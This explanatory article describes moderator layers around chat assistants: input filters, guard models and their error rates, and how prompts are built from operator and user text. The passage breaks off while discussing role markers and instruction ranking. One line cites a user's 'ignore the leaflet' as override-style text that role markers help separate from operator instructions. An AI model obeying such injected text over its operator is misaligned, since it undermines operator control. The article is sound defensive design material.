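# Moderator layers between users and language models in conversational systems

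## What a moderator layer is and where the idea came from

A moderator layer is software that sits between the users of a chat assistant and the language model that writes the assistant's replies. It screens what the user types, builds the text that the model receives, keeps a record of the conversation and checks the reply before the user reads it. Some layers do only part of this. Developers seldom use the term "moderator layer". Depending on their background, they speak of guardrails, a proxy, a dialogue manager or a harness, and the meanings of these terms overlap.

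Such software is needed because a language model on its own only continues text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(w_(n+1) | w_1 … w_n), which gives the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a sequence of n tokens. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the text is complete. To make a dialogue agent, developers place the model inside a turn-taking system, which alternates the model's text with the user's, and give it an opening prompt that sets the scene like a script.

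The calls don't change the model's parameters either, so the model retains nothing of a user's first message when the second arrives. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full history with every request. Resending the history makes the model appear to remember the conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also describes its text generation requests as stateless.

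Resending the transcript with each message uses more tokens as the conversation grows. If each turn (one user message and the reply) adds 300 tokens, the twentieth request carries about 6,000 tokens and the twenty requests together carry about 63,000. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to keep the transcript on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. Anthropic deletes such a thread within an hour of its last use, while OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days unless the programmer switches storage off. Wherever the transcript is stored, the model still works from the earlier text at each turn, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

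A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, including standing instructions, the transcript, attached documents and the new reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Context windows* gives one million for the company's recent models, which is enough for almost any chat. Anthropic warns, though, that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, so the software's choice of what to include matters even when everything would fit. When it doesn't fit, the software has to leave some of it out. ChatGPT cuts long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave.

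Inside the window, the conversation is a list of messages, each with a role. The user role marks what the person typed, the assistant role marks the model's replies, and the system role marks the standing instructions from whoever operates the assistant, known as the system prompt. Companies differ on the details. OpenAI, for example, reserves system messages for itself, gives the firm that built the application a separate developer role, and adds a tool role for the output of programs. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages.

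The surrounding application, not the model, always sets the role of a message. The prompt is the model's only record of the conversation, and the application can even insert assistant messages that the model did not write. Both companies' interfaces accept such messages.

### One turn as a loop

The work of a full moderator layer at turn number t comes down to five steps.

1. The layer screens the user's message, u_t, in the light of the session state, s_t, which is its record of the conversation so far. It lets the message through, alters it, redirects it or blocks it.
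2. It builds the prompt: p_t = C(u_t, s_t, policy). Here p_t is the whole text that goes to the model, policy stands for the operator's rules, and C is the procedure that combines them.
3. It sends the prompt to the model, M, and obtains a reply: y_t = M(p_t).
4. It checks y_t against the policy and shows it, changes it, withholds it or asks the model for another.
5. It updates the record, and the new state, s_(t+1), is ready for the next message.

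In the third step, M's only argument is p_t, so the session state and the policy can influence what the model writes only through p_t. A fact that C leaves out has no effect on the reply, even if the layer has stored it. C is usually ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input, but M draws its tokens from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. This unpredictability is a large part of the reason for the fourth step.

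Designers have begun to write C in a dedicated notation. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes one in which a system message might consist of a constant block of instructions, a list of available tools and the date at turn t. Loops and conditions determine which other items enter the prompt. Some researchers call software that specialises in this step "prompt middleware".

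Two details of the loop are easy to get wrong. If the layer blocks a message in the first step, the model never runs, so the layer has to supply the reply itself, usually a prewritten sentence. The record also has to contain the reply that the user actually saw. If the fourth step replaces a reply but the fifth step stores the original, the next turn's prompt will include an answer the user never received, and the model will continue from it.

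Screening can serve purposes other than safety. *Modular Conversational Agents for Surveys and Interviews* (2024) proposes an interviewing agent with separate modules for prompts, session variables and conversational logic. A language model on the survey organisation's own machines first examines each answer to protect the respondent's privacy.

### Two customers with one question

A parent with a feverish child might ask the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website how much of a painkiller is safe to take. The answer is on the package leaflet, so a refusal would protect nobody and would send the parent to search elsewhere.

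Another visitor types the same sentence, but three turns earlier they wrote that they saw no point in going on. The leaflet is now the wrong reply. A good reply would address the earlier remark and offer a way to reach a person who can help.

In the loop's notation, u_t is identical in the two conversations and only s_t differs. A filter that examines only the latest message has to treat both customers alike, so it fails one of them whatever its setting. The model might well respond to the earlier remark without any filter, provided that C has included the remark in the prompt rather than trimming it from the transcript to save tokens.

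### What does not count as a moderator layer

The pharmacy's assistant will behave with some care even without a moderator layer, because the model's developer has trained it to. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) distinguishes between internal and external safeguards. Developers build internal safeguards into the model by adjusting its parameters with example answers or human ratings of its replies. External safeguards are classifiers or other language models that monitor or filter text entering or leaving the model. Only external safeguards belong to a moderator layer. A pharmacy that rents its model cannot retrain it after a complaint, but it can change a rule in its own software the same day.

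A system prompt by itself does not make a layer either. The pharmacy could put a page of instructions before every conversation, including what to do when a customer seems to be in distress, but whether the replies follow it would depend on the model alone. OpenAI's ranking of roles is meant to make models follow such instructions, but the company concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document that sets out the ranking. Even with only a system prompt, code has to store the transcript and attach the page, which looks like a small version of the second and fifth steps, so the border is partly a matter of convention. A sensible place to draw it is where the code starts to act differently depending on what the message or the record contains.

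The word "moderator" also has an older sense, a person who guides a discussion, and language models now do that job too. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) with a language model as facilitator picked the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups that deliberated on their own. The model in that experiment helps people who are talking to one another, whereas a moderator layer handles the messages between one person and a model.

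*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that is a harder case for the definition, because a single model of up to 175 billion parameters performs nearly every function that other designs give to separate components. Meta opened the chatbot to adults in the United States. When a message arrives, the model first outputs whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored memories. If a search is needed, the model writes the query, an outside search engine returns documents, and the model extracts a useful passage from them. If neither is needed, it picks out something from the conversation to build the reply around. It then writes the reply from this material. It also condenses what was said into a line for storage, such as "I have a black cat." A control code in the input specifies which of these tasks the model performs.

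BlenderBot 3 moves only part of the moderator layer into the model. Most of the judgement is in the model's parameters, but the loop and the state stay outside. Each task is a separate call, and ordinary code has to insert the control code, run the search, store the line about the cat and pass the output of one call to the next. That code also has to ration space in the context window, which in the larger versions of the model held 2,048 tokens, about a five-hundredth of what GPT-6 Astra's holds. When the stored memories did not fit, the software passed on a sample of them.

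The public version also had a more obvious moderator layer. A separate classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and if either check flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject. The team had written fixed messages for some topics, including intent to self-harm. The previous BlenderBot had relied on safety training inside the model. Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier this time because their evaluations indicated that it was safer and kept the bot just as engaging. So a moderator layer may consist of language models, even the same model that writes the replies, as long as each function is a separate step whose result the surrounding code can act on.

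### From dialogue managers to proxies

Software of this kind is older than large language models. A system that books flights by telephone has one component that turns the caller's words into a structured request and another that turns the system's decisions into speech. The dialogue manager sits between them, and it alone keeps a record of the conversation and chooses the next step. If a caller says only "Lisbon", the manager checks which question it last asked to determine whether Lisbon is the departure or the destination. It also checks which details are still missing, so it can ask for the date next or skip that question if the caller has already given it.

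The classic version was controllable, meaning that the dialogue reliably did what its designer specified, but this took a lot of work. Designers had to decide in advance what users could mean, which states the dialogue could be in and which replies the system could give.

Researchers who replaced the fixed replies with trained models kept the surrounding structure. *MACA* (2017) presents a pipeline in which one stage processes the user's text before it reaches the dialogue model and another processes the model's output. Restrictions such as banned phrases and maximum sentence length are stored separately and must be independent of the model, so a researcher can change the model and keep the rules. Operators today want to do much the same when they switch from one vendor's language model to another's.

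The Alexa Prize was a competition aimed at open-ended conversation, where there is no form to fill in. Amazon let university teams test their bots on volunteers with Alexa devices. *Gunrock 2.0* (Liang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes an entry from the University of California, Davis, that contains most of the loop. Amazon's speech recogniser delivers the user's words with a confidence score. If the score is low, the bot asks the user to repeat. If a classifier or a word list detects profanity, the bot tells the user that the topic is inappropriate and suggests another. In both cases the later components don't run. Otherwise, twelve language-understanding components analyse the text, and a selector passes the turn to a module for films, sports, animals or some other topic. Each module has its own dialogue flow, a path through the conversation that a designer wrote in advance.

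After its turn, the module sets a label (CONTINUE, UNCLEAR or STOP) that the selector uses when the next message arrives. A state manager writes the dialogue state and the user's attributes to a database. The reply comes from hand-written templates, a neural generator or the web, and web content goes through a separate profanity check.

Users rated this version 3.73 out of 5 over one week in 2020, against 3.62 for the team's 2018 bot. The ratings measured how willing people were to talk to the bot again. The team had changed so much between the two versions that the gain cannot be attributed to the dialogue manager. *Audrey* (2020), a bot built outside Davis on the same Amazon toolkit, has a similar division into understanding, dialogue policy and generation.

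In Gunrock 2.0, the layer handled most of the conversation, and the neural generator was one of several sources of sentences. Large language models reversed this balance. They could reply fluently to anything, and the designer's difficulty was keeping them to a plan. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu et al., 2023) therefore gave the old dialogue manager a new position, as a program that "acts like a proxy between the user and the LLM".

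By 2026 the broader term was "harness", meaning all the software around a model that carries out tasks with tools. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop that the mainstream harnesses share. The program sets up the system prompt, assembles the state of the conversation, calls the model, routes the output to the user or to a tool, collects the tool's result, and checks whether the text is long enough to need condensing. The loop covers prompt building and session state thoroughly, but no step screens the user's message or reviews the final reply. The safety rules are one component of the system prompt, so compliance depends on the model. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems handle safety with separate guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages and replies against a safety policy. One filter checks messages before they reach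 the main model and another checks its replies, and each requires an extra run of the guard model at every turn.

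## Screening the user's message

An input filter carries out the first step of the loop, deciding whether to allow, block, alter or redirect the user's message. It can alter a message by replacing a card number with asterisks, for example. Redirecting sends the user to something other than the usual model, such as a member of staff or a page with a helpline number.

Most filters that operators download or rent return a label or a number, and a few lines of the operator's own code use it to make this decision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a typical filter from the company Astroware AI. The filter returns a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence score, and the application can then allow, block, route, review or log the message. Logging and later review don't change the current turn, so they can accompany any of the four decisions.

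Separating the label from the action matters most with self-harm. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski et al., 2026) presents two Polish-language filters with a self-harm category. It recommends that a flag in that category direct the user to a crisis line, on the grounds that these users need support, which a bare refusal doesn't provide.

### Safety filters and topic filters

A safety filter blocks harmful requests, while a topic filter blocks requests unrelated to the assistant's purpose. A bank needs both. A safety filter would allow a customer's request for a history essay, which is harmless but costs the bank money to generate. A topic filter would allow a request for help with a fraudulent loan application, because the request is about banking.

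NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, part of the manual for an eight-billion-parameter topic filter, shows how such a filter works. The filter reads the operator's written rules and then the conversation, which ends with the new message. It returns either "on-topic" or "off-topic". If the rules describe a banking assistant, everything outside banking is off-topic by default, and the operator can also exclude subjects within banking, such as cryptocurrency. Mistakes are most likely where subjects overlap. A customer who asks whether their card will work in Barcelona is asking about both banking and travel, and a poorly written rule against discussing travel would block a question they need answered.

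Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) describe Jill Watson, an early ChatGPT-based assistant that filtered messages for both relevance and harmful content. It answered Georgia Tech students' questions using the course's documents. ChatGPT first rewrote each question so that it made sense by itself, turning "When is it due?" into a question about Assignment 2. A second call to ChatGPT then sorted the question into a category, such as course content, greetings or questions about Jill Watson itself. If the question fitted no category, the assistant treated it as irrelevant and sent the student a fixed, polite request to change or rephrase it. Separately, OpenAI's moderation service checked both the student's message and the finished reply for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

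The researchers tested Jill Watson with 20 requests for insults. It declined 98% of the time, compared with 68% for an assistant built on OpenAI's standard service. The topic filter explains much of Jill Watson's result, because a request for an insult has nothing to do with the course. When the researchers tied the requests to course matters, the rates fell to 82% for Jill Watson and 5% for the other assistant.

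Taneja and colleagues concede that the topic filter may reject relevant questions, but they don't measure how often. They also compared the new assistant with its predecessor, which could give only prewritten answers and so could not generate insults. On 150 questions about the course, the old system gave acceptable answers to 26% and the new one to 77%.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

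The simplest filter checks the message against a word list and returns a match or no match. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But the words in a harmful request also appear in journalism, legal analysis and victim support, and many harmful requests contain no alarming words.

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, measured how much a word list misses. Their test set contains 652 conversations from ProsocialDialog, a public collection of English dialogues between users and AI assistants. They balanced the set between conversations labeled harmful and benign and dropped ambiguous ones, which makes the test easier than real traffic. A list with words such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse" found only 32% of the harmful conversations, though 95% of those it flagged were harmful.

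The first of these figures is the filter's precision, P, the share of its flags that are correct. The second is its recall, R, the share of harmful items that it catches. Researchers often combine them into a single score, F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The word list's F1 is 48%, whereas an ordinary average would be 64%, which overstates its performance.

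A trained classifier reads the whole message and returns a score between 0 and 1, often one for each category of harm. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any message that scores above it. Wróbel and colleagues trained their classifier on 6,885 Polish texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. If 66% of the raters called a text hateful, the training target was 0.66 instead of 1. The score therefore estimates the share of people who would object to a message, and the threshold sets the share above which the filter flags it.

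Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The first version of the smaller Polish classifier flagged messages about crime too readily, so the team adjusted the threshold for that category without changing the training procedure. Precision on real user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, but recall on a separate set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a threshold for each category, so an operator can accept more false alarms where a miss would be dangerous and fewer where most questions are innocent.

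OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this kind infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples and is never given the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Alternatively, a developer can give a language model the written policy along with the message and ask it to classify the message. A general chat model can do this, as in Jill Watson's sorting step. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically for the task, and it also returns its reasoning. With this approach, a video game forum could write a policy against discussing cheats and apply it the same day.

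OpenAI acknowledges two drawbacks of written policies. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and a model that reasons about every message is slow and uses a lot of computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the messages they flag to a reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

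Reasoning doesn't reliably improve a moderator's verdict. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's newest filter on written policies with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised F1 from 72% to 83% on a policy for a game company but lowered it from 86% to 73% on a policy for a film company.

### Guard models

Guard models fall between classifiers and policy readers. Like policy readers, they can read a message in context, but their developers have trained them on a particular list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reads text and images and returns "safe" or "unsafe", along with any categories the content violates, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. IBM's Granite Guardian, now at version 4.1, checks a message against a single criterion, such as whether it contains profanity, and answers yes or no. IBM also lets operators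 write their own criteria but advises testing them first. The Nemotron model, released in August 2026, can use a written policy instead of its built-in list of harms.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for messages that some operators would allow and others would not. To find such messages, the developers trained one model to be strict and another to be lenient, and applied the new label wherever the two disagreed. Each operator chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

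*HaloGuard 1.0* compares several guards on the same seven English test sets of user messages:

| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Astroware | 0.8 billion | 90.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | Alibaba | 8 billion | 86.2% |
| NemoGuard | NVIDIA | 8 billion | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 75.9% |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Google | 27 billion | 70.0% |

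The smallest guard scores highest and the largest scores lowest, so size alone doesn't determine performance, although the leading guard's developer compiled the comparison. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average of 90.0% for the same version of its guard, almost four points above the figure in the table, because it takes the better of the two modes on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode before the messages arrive, and either mode alone averages about 86%.

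The results for the two modes also show how much the labelling of harmful content varies between test sets. Loose mode scores 83% on ToxicChat and strict mode 69%, while on Aegis strict mode scores 91% and loose mode 76%. The guard's underlying judgement is the same in both modes, so a benchmark score depends in large part on whether the people who labelled the test set used the same threshold for harm as the guard.

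A guard model's recall, the share of unsafe content it catches, can vary widely from test to test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples of familiar harms such as violence, hate speech and threats. Qwen's four-billion-parameter guard had the best recall, 84%, while some larger models missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen guard on rules extracted from 17 regulatory documents, with messages in 13 language settings. The guard caught 40% of the violations in a simple set of messages and 4% in a harder set with more local context.

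OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% and 72% in that test. Its lead over the Qwen guard must be partly because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each message, whereas the Qwen guard relied only on the harms it had learned in training. Even with the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable messages in the simple set.

### Performance outside English

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and Nemotron's developers trained it on 12. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, but this is a limited handicap, at least in the larger European languages. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% for the company's top four guards on GuardBench, an independent benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. The underlying language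 model could already process these languages, and some of the guard's English training carried over to them.

A guard trained for a specific language can perform nearly as well as its English version. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 84% to 85% on user messages for guards trained separately for ten languages of the Indian subcontinent, including Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. The English version scores 86%.

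However, multilingual figures from different teams are hard to compare. Singh and colleagues report F1 scores for Qwen3Guard of 96% on the multilingual test set MultiJail and 65% on another, XSafety. Zhao and colleagues report at most 77% and 28% for any size of the same guard on test sets with the same names. Differences in mode, languages or scoring could each explain some of the gap. A pharmacy in Warsaw should probably ignore both sets of numbers and test the guard on its own customers' messages.

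### Why most flags can be wrong

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that a filter wrongly flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 4.3% for its smaller model. *Exstill* (2026) reports 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, against 9.8% for a newer guard called Polyglot-DC2. The harmless items in a benchmark are often chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so a filter may do better on ordinary traffic. But almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so even a low rate can mean many wrongly flagged messages.

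Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will make 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. If the system blocks every flagged message, about 91% of the 10,940 blocked messages will be acceptable.

In general, if b is the share of messages that are harmful (the base rate), r the filter's recall and f its false positive rate, then

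precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When very few messages are harmful, the false positive rate must also be very low, or false alarms will far outnumber correct flags. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and recall stays the same, false alarms drop to about 500 and the share of flagged messages that are harmful rises to about 66%.

These effects don't show up on a balanced test set. With 500 harmful messages and 500 acceptable ones, the original filter would make 475 correct flags and five false ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 97%. On the million messages, its F1 is about 16%.

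Wróbel and colleagues found much the same with real users. They ran several guards on 3,000 random prompts from people using Polish language models, and annotators checked every prompt that at least one guard flagged. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 19% of the prompts, and only 11% of its flags were correct under the guard's own definitions of harm. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's previous generation, flagged 11% of the prompts, and 14% of its flags were correct. The team's own smaller classifier flagged under 3%, and 78% of its flags were correct. Nobody checked the prompts that every guard had passed, so the test doesn't measure how much harm each guard missed, and it favours guards that flag few prompts.

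Long messages make false alarms even more likely. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes splitting a long text into overlapping windows, checking each one and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. This covers all of a pasted document, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the 4.3% rate applied to every window and the errors were independent, five harmless windows would trigger a false alarm about 20% of the time.

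Operators usually can't cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% by moving the threshold, since recall would fall too, but they can add a second filter. In the worked example, the first filter sends 10,940 messages, about 1% of the traffic, to a slower and more thorough model. If that model clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the correct flags, about 500 false alarms remain, as many as a single filter with a 0.05% false positive rate would produce. OpenAI's arrangement for biology and self-harm follows this pattern.

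What the moderator does with a flagged message matters as much as its error rate. If a false alarm adds a helpline number to an otherwise normal answer, the user spends an extra second reading, but if it blocks the message, the user gets no answer.

### Learning the rules from labelled conversations

A language model moderator needs a written policy, and first drafts tend to flag too much. In Lattice, a method from Broadhurst and colleagues, a language model drafts the policy and then revises it against labelled examples. The method starts from 100 conversations, balanced between harmful and benign, and repeats three steps up to ten times.

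1. A model extends each conversation into a simulated exchange of three turns, and the current rules are put to the test on the result. The whole set counts as triggered if any one rule fires.
2. The program compares the outcome with the label and computes precision, recall and F1.
3. A model edits the rules. It narrows those that caused false alarms and broadens those that narrowly missed something harmful. If no existing rule comes close to a missed case, it writes a new one. It also deletes rules that never fire and merges those that overlap.

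If a round of edits lowers F1, the program goes back to the best earlier set.

The first draft had 23 rules and an F1 of 82%. By the seventh round, there were 6 rules and F1 had reached 93%. Precision rose from 73% to 91%, while recall rose only from 94% to 96%. The first draft already caught nearly everything harmful, and the later rounds mostly reduced the number of harmless messages flagged by mistake. The run took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

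Those scores come from the 100 conversations that shaped the rules. Lattice scored an F1 of 91% on the 652 conversations it had not used, compared with 66% for a version of Llama Guard 3 and 87% for NeMo Guardrails, the proxy toolkit. Of the conversations Llama Guard flagged, 98% were harmful, but it missed half of the harmful ones.

The method can follow its examples very closely. One finished rule covers illegal and unsafe behaviour in general but also singles out unauthorised activities in correctional facilities, presumably because one of the 100 conversations involved a prison. The clause does no harm, and a human editor could quickly delete it, which is an advantage of plain-English rules over a classifier's parameters.

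The larger worry is the low base rate of harmful messages. A precision of 90% and a recall of 93% on a balanced test imply a false positive rate of about 10%. If the rules kept that rate on the million messages, they would raise roughly 100,000 false alarms while catching 930 harmful messages, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. To use Lattice on live traffic, an operator would need to train it on far more harmless conversations.

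### The pharmacy's two customers

If a worried parent and a visitor in distress ask the same question about doses, none of these methods can distinguish them by that question alone. The topic filter allows both messages because a pharmacy's assistant is meant to answer questions about doses.

More training data wouldn't help a filter that reads only the message. Even with perfect data, it would learn only what share of the people who ask this question are in danger. If the share is one in a thousand, the right score for both customers is 0.001. The pharmacy could redirect everyone who asks to a reply that gives the dose on the leaflet and a helpline number. That would barely inconvenience the parent, but the visitor would still learn the dose.

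Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's topic filter can both read earlier turns along with the newest message, so a filter could take the visitor's earlier remark into account if the layer passes it on.

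## Building the prompt the model receives

At every turn, the layer has to choose what text to send to the model. This is prompt construction, procedure C in the loop. In prompt engineering, a person writes the instructions beforehand, tests the wording and revises it until the replies are good enough. The pharmacy's staff might finish that in a week and leave the instructions unchanged for months, while their software constructs a new prompt for every customer message.

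Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2024), in *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models*, divide a constructed prompt into four parts. In simplified notation,

p_t = σ(I, K_t, R, H_t)

where I is the standing instructions, K_t the context at turn t (a personality to play, say, or a summary of old turns), R the instructions on how to word the reply, and H_t the recent conversation. The function σ puts the parts in order. For a chatbot with a personality, the team put the conversation last. For one that discussed a picture with the user, they moved the description of the picture to the end, near the user's newest message, so that the model would concentrate on the picture and not on the earlier conversation.

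Raters scored conversations in French from 1 to 5. With the same 13-billion-parameter model, the full prompt scored 3.40 for seeming human and a shorter one 2.74, though coherence hardly changed (3.88 against 3.78). But in a separate comparison, LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, ranked slightly lower with the full prompt than with the short one.

### One prompt, piece by piece

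For the visitor in distress, the pharmacy's software might send the following prompt. The second column gives the role the software attaches to each part.

| Part | Role | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role description | Developer | Pharmacy | You answer customers' questions for Linden Pharmacy. |
| Standing instructions | Developer | Pharmacy | Use only the leaflet for facts about medicines. If a customer seems to be in distress, respond to that first and offer the helpline. |
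| Selected example | Developer | A pharmacist | Example of a good answer: "Take the tablets with water (leaflet, section 3)." |
| Retrieved document | Developer | Manufacturer | Leaflet, section 3: Do not exceed the dose on the pack. Ask a pharmacist before combining painkillers. |
| Summary of earlier turns | Developer | A language model | The customer asked about opening hours and later wrote that they saw no point in going on. |
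| Prefix | User | Pharmacy | The customer's new message: |
| User's message | User | Customer | How much of this painkiller is safe to take? |
| Suffix | User | Pharmacy | Reply in no more than four sentences. |

The customer wrote nine of the prompt's 98 words and doesn't see the rest. Without the summary, the worried parent's question would produce the same prompt, and the instruction about distress would have nothing to apply to.

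The software finds the leaflet passage by searching for the medicine's name, and it can pick the example in a similar way from answers that pharmacists have approved. If the search returns the leaflet for the wrong strength of tablet, the model may follow every instruction and still give a wrong answer.

A text's role doesn't always match its author. The pharmacy wrote the prefix and suffix, but they carry the user role because they sit inside the customer's message. The manufacturer's leaflet carries the pharmacy's role. This matters when instructions conflict, because models learn to rank instructions by role and have no other reliable sign of who wrote them.

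### How much of the prompt the user controls

The pharmacy doesn't have to give customers a text box. *Prompt Middleware* (MacNeil, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to connect an interface to a language model. They differ in how much of the prompt the user controls.

With a static prompt, an expert writes the whole request in advance and the designer assigns it to a button. A customer who clicks "Check side effects" benefits from the expert's wording without any effort, but can't adjust it.

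A template-based prompt has gaps that the user fills by choosing from options. The team's example is FeedbackBuffet, a writing assistant built on GPT-3. A student pastes in a draft and selects the type of feedback, its tone and how abstract it should be. The program inserts these choices into a template based on research into good feedback. The student can control only what the designer thought to offer. The menus also show what the assistant can do, which isn't obvious from an empty text box.

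A free-form prompt gives the user full control but no help. MacNeil and colleagues planned to compare the three approaches but report no experiment, so their argument for a trade-off between control and help is reasonable but untested.

Most chat assistants combine these approaches, since the user types freely but the software places the message inside a prompt that the operator wrote. Menus make the dialogue easier to control because the operator can test every combination of options before launch. This advantage shrinks if the template also accepts free text, as FeedbackBuffet's does for the student's draft.

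### Text before and after the message

Koyuturk, Yavari and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts*, built a chatbot for lessons about social media. Their software gives the teacher four text fields, all hidden from the student:

- an initial prompt, which goes ahead of the whole conversation;
- a prefix, which goes in front of each student message;
- a suffix, which goes behind each student message;
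- a final prompt, which follows the newest message.

The teacher also decides whether the chatbot opens the conversation and whether the initial prompt stays in place when the conversation grows too long.

The researchers tried the chatbot only on themselves. ChatGPT often slipped out of the teacher's role by lecturing in essay form, behaving like a therapist or writing the student's answers as well as its own questions. Even a line break at the end of the prompt could affect the conversation. The researchers present two prompts that worked better. One described the lesson as a loop in which the chatbot explains one aspect, asks one short question, waits for the answer, gives feedback and moves on to the next aspect. This is a dialogue flow written in plain English, but no code enforces it, and the chatbot still sometimes produced essays.

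Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (2026) tracked conversations for 50 turns and found that accuracy declined even when the model had only one constraint, set in the first turn. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell again, often more sharply.

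The case for a suffix is that repeating the instruction helps. *DIAL* (2026) proposes a method for steering models and compares it with ordinary prompting. By the tenth turn, ordinary prompting had an overall score of 0.25 when only the first turn contained the instruction, and 1.34 when every turn restated it. For the pharmacy, this would mean adding a sentence of a few tokens to each message.

### What happens when the oldest turns go

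The interface that Koyuturk and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens per request. If the standing instructions take 500 tokens and each turn takes 300, only five turns fit. Their software cut the conversation to the permitted length, which could remove the initial prompt along with the early messages. A teacher could prevent this by pinning the initial prompt, but the software then had to cut more of the conversation.

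*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a program for designing chatbots through feedback on their replies. The designer chats with a draft version, sees three candidate replies at each turn and praises, criticises or rewrites one. A language model turns this feedback into a written rule, called a principle. Each prompt contains a description of the chatbot, the principles and the conversation. If the prompt is too long, the program removes the oldest turns until the rest fits.

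In the team's user study, one participant told a holiday-planning chatbot that she was travelling with two young children. When she later asked for hikes, she praised one of the three candidate replies because it described its hikes as suitable for young children. The program then wrote this principle: "Consider information previously inputted by the user when providing recommendations."

If the conversation had continued until the program removed the first turn, the prompt would have kept the principle but lost the mention of the children. The model would then have had an instruction to consider earlier information that was no longer in the prompt. Petridis and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but it is a predictable weakness of deleting the oldest turns first, because people tend to explain their circumstances at the beginning and rarely repeat them. Keeping the turn isn't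 always enough, since two of the three candidate replies didn't mention the children even though the first turn was presumably still in the prompt.

Today's context windows rarely force such cuts, but operators may still make them to save money. Some layers replace old turns with a summary or retrieve only the relevant ones. These layers need to handle standing instructions separately. A request to keep all replies under 200 words is unrelated to the topic of most later messages, so a search by topic will tend to miss it. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95 without the component that stores standing instructions separately.

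### Telling the operator's text from the user's

A language model receives a prompt as one long sequence of tokens. The software inserts special tokens, called role markers, at the start of each message to indicate its role. These help the model distinguish a customer's message, such as "ignore the leaflet", from text the pharmacy wrote.

Markers are of little use unless the model has learned to act on them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models often gave operator instructions no more priority than text from users or third parties. They proposed a ranking of sources and trained a model to follow it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) mathematically define OpenAI's current ranking of roles, in which tool results come last, below the user.

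Let B_0 be the set of all possible replies and A_i the set of replies that the instructions from role i allow, starting with the highest role. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ A_i, if the two sets have at least one reply in common;
B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise.

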